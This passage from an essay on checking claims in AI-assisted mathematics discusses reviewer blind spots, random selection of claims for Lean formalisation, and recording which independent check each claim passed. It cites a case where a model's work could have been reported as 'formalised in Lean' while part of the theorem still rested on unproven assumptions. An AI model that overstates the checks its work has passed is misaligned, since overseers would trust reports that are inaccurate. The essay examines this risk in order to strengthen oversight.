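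Most claims about the world cannot be proved, such as whether an experiment on one model reveals much about another. A developer can wait to see how things turn out, but as Bowkis and colleagues argue, a dangerous model may be in use by then. Review by new experts is often the best check available for such claims, even though it is the check most likely to rely on the same beliefs as the original review.

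How a developer chooses claims to check matters as much as the method. Developers naturally pick the claims that someone doubts, which leaves out joint misses because neither the model nor its reviewers doubt them. Suppose 10 of 1,000 claims are joint misses. If a developer formalises the 50 claims that the model or a reviewer has questioned, the proofs will expose none of the 10. Formalising 50 claims chosen at random would expose at least one about 40 percent of the time. Checking every claim avoids the problem, and easy formalisation is valuable in large part because it makes this practical.

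### Naming the check a claim has passed

A checkability rating depends on the model's estimate of its reviewer. The report could instead list the independent check that each claim has already passed. The table compares these two approaches for an invented research paper.

| Claim | Rated checkability | Independent check passed |
|---|---|---|
| Main theorem | 70% | Lean proof with standard axioms; an outside topologist compared the formal statement with the paper |
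| Prose proof of the theorem | 80% | None |
| Simulation code | 90% | 2,000 tests written by another team |
| Extension from two dimensions to three | 99% | None |

The extension has the highest rating because the model and its reviewers both find it obvious. The last column does not depend on how obvious the extension seems, so it gives the overseer a reason to have the claim checked even if the model does not suspect an error.

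Some mathematicians already describe their work this way. *A Resolution of Erdős Problem 768* (2026) names the versions of Lean and its library that checked the main theorem. It reports that the formal statement matches the printed one, adds no hypotheses and uses only the standard axioms. It also discloses that one ingredient has a weaker error bound in the formal proof than in the paper, and explains that the weaker bound is enough. A reader can rerun the check instead of trusting the description. According to Lean FRO, which develops Lean, Kim Morrison launched Palomar, a public registry of Lean-verified mathematics, in August 2026.

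The record should come from the checking tool where possible, since a model can be mistaken about which checks it ran. It also has to be specific. In the equidistribution project, GPT-5.6 Sol had repaired the gaps and their formal proofs in early August, and a report at that point could have described the paper as "formalised in Lean". About a week later, a comparison of the Lean version with the paper showed that part of the main theorem still depended on extra assumptions that nobody had proved from the paper's own.
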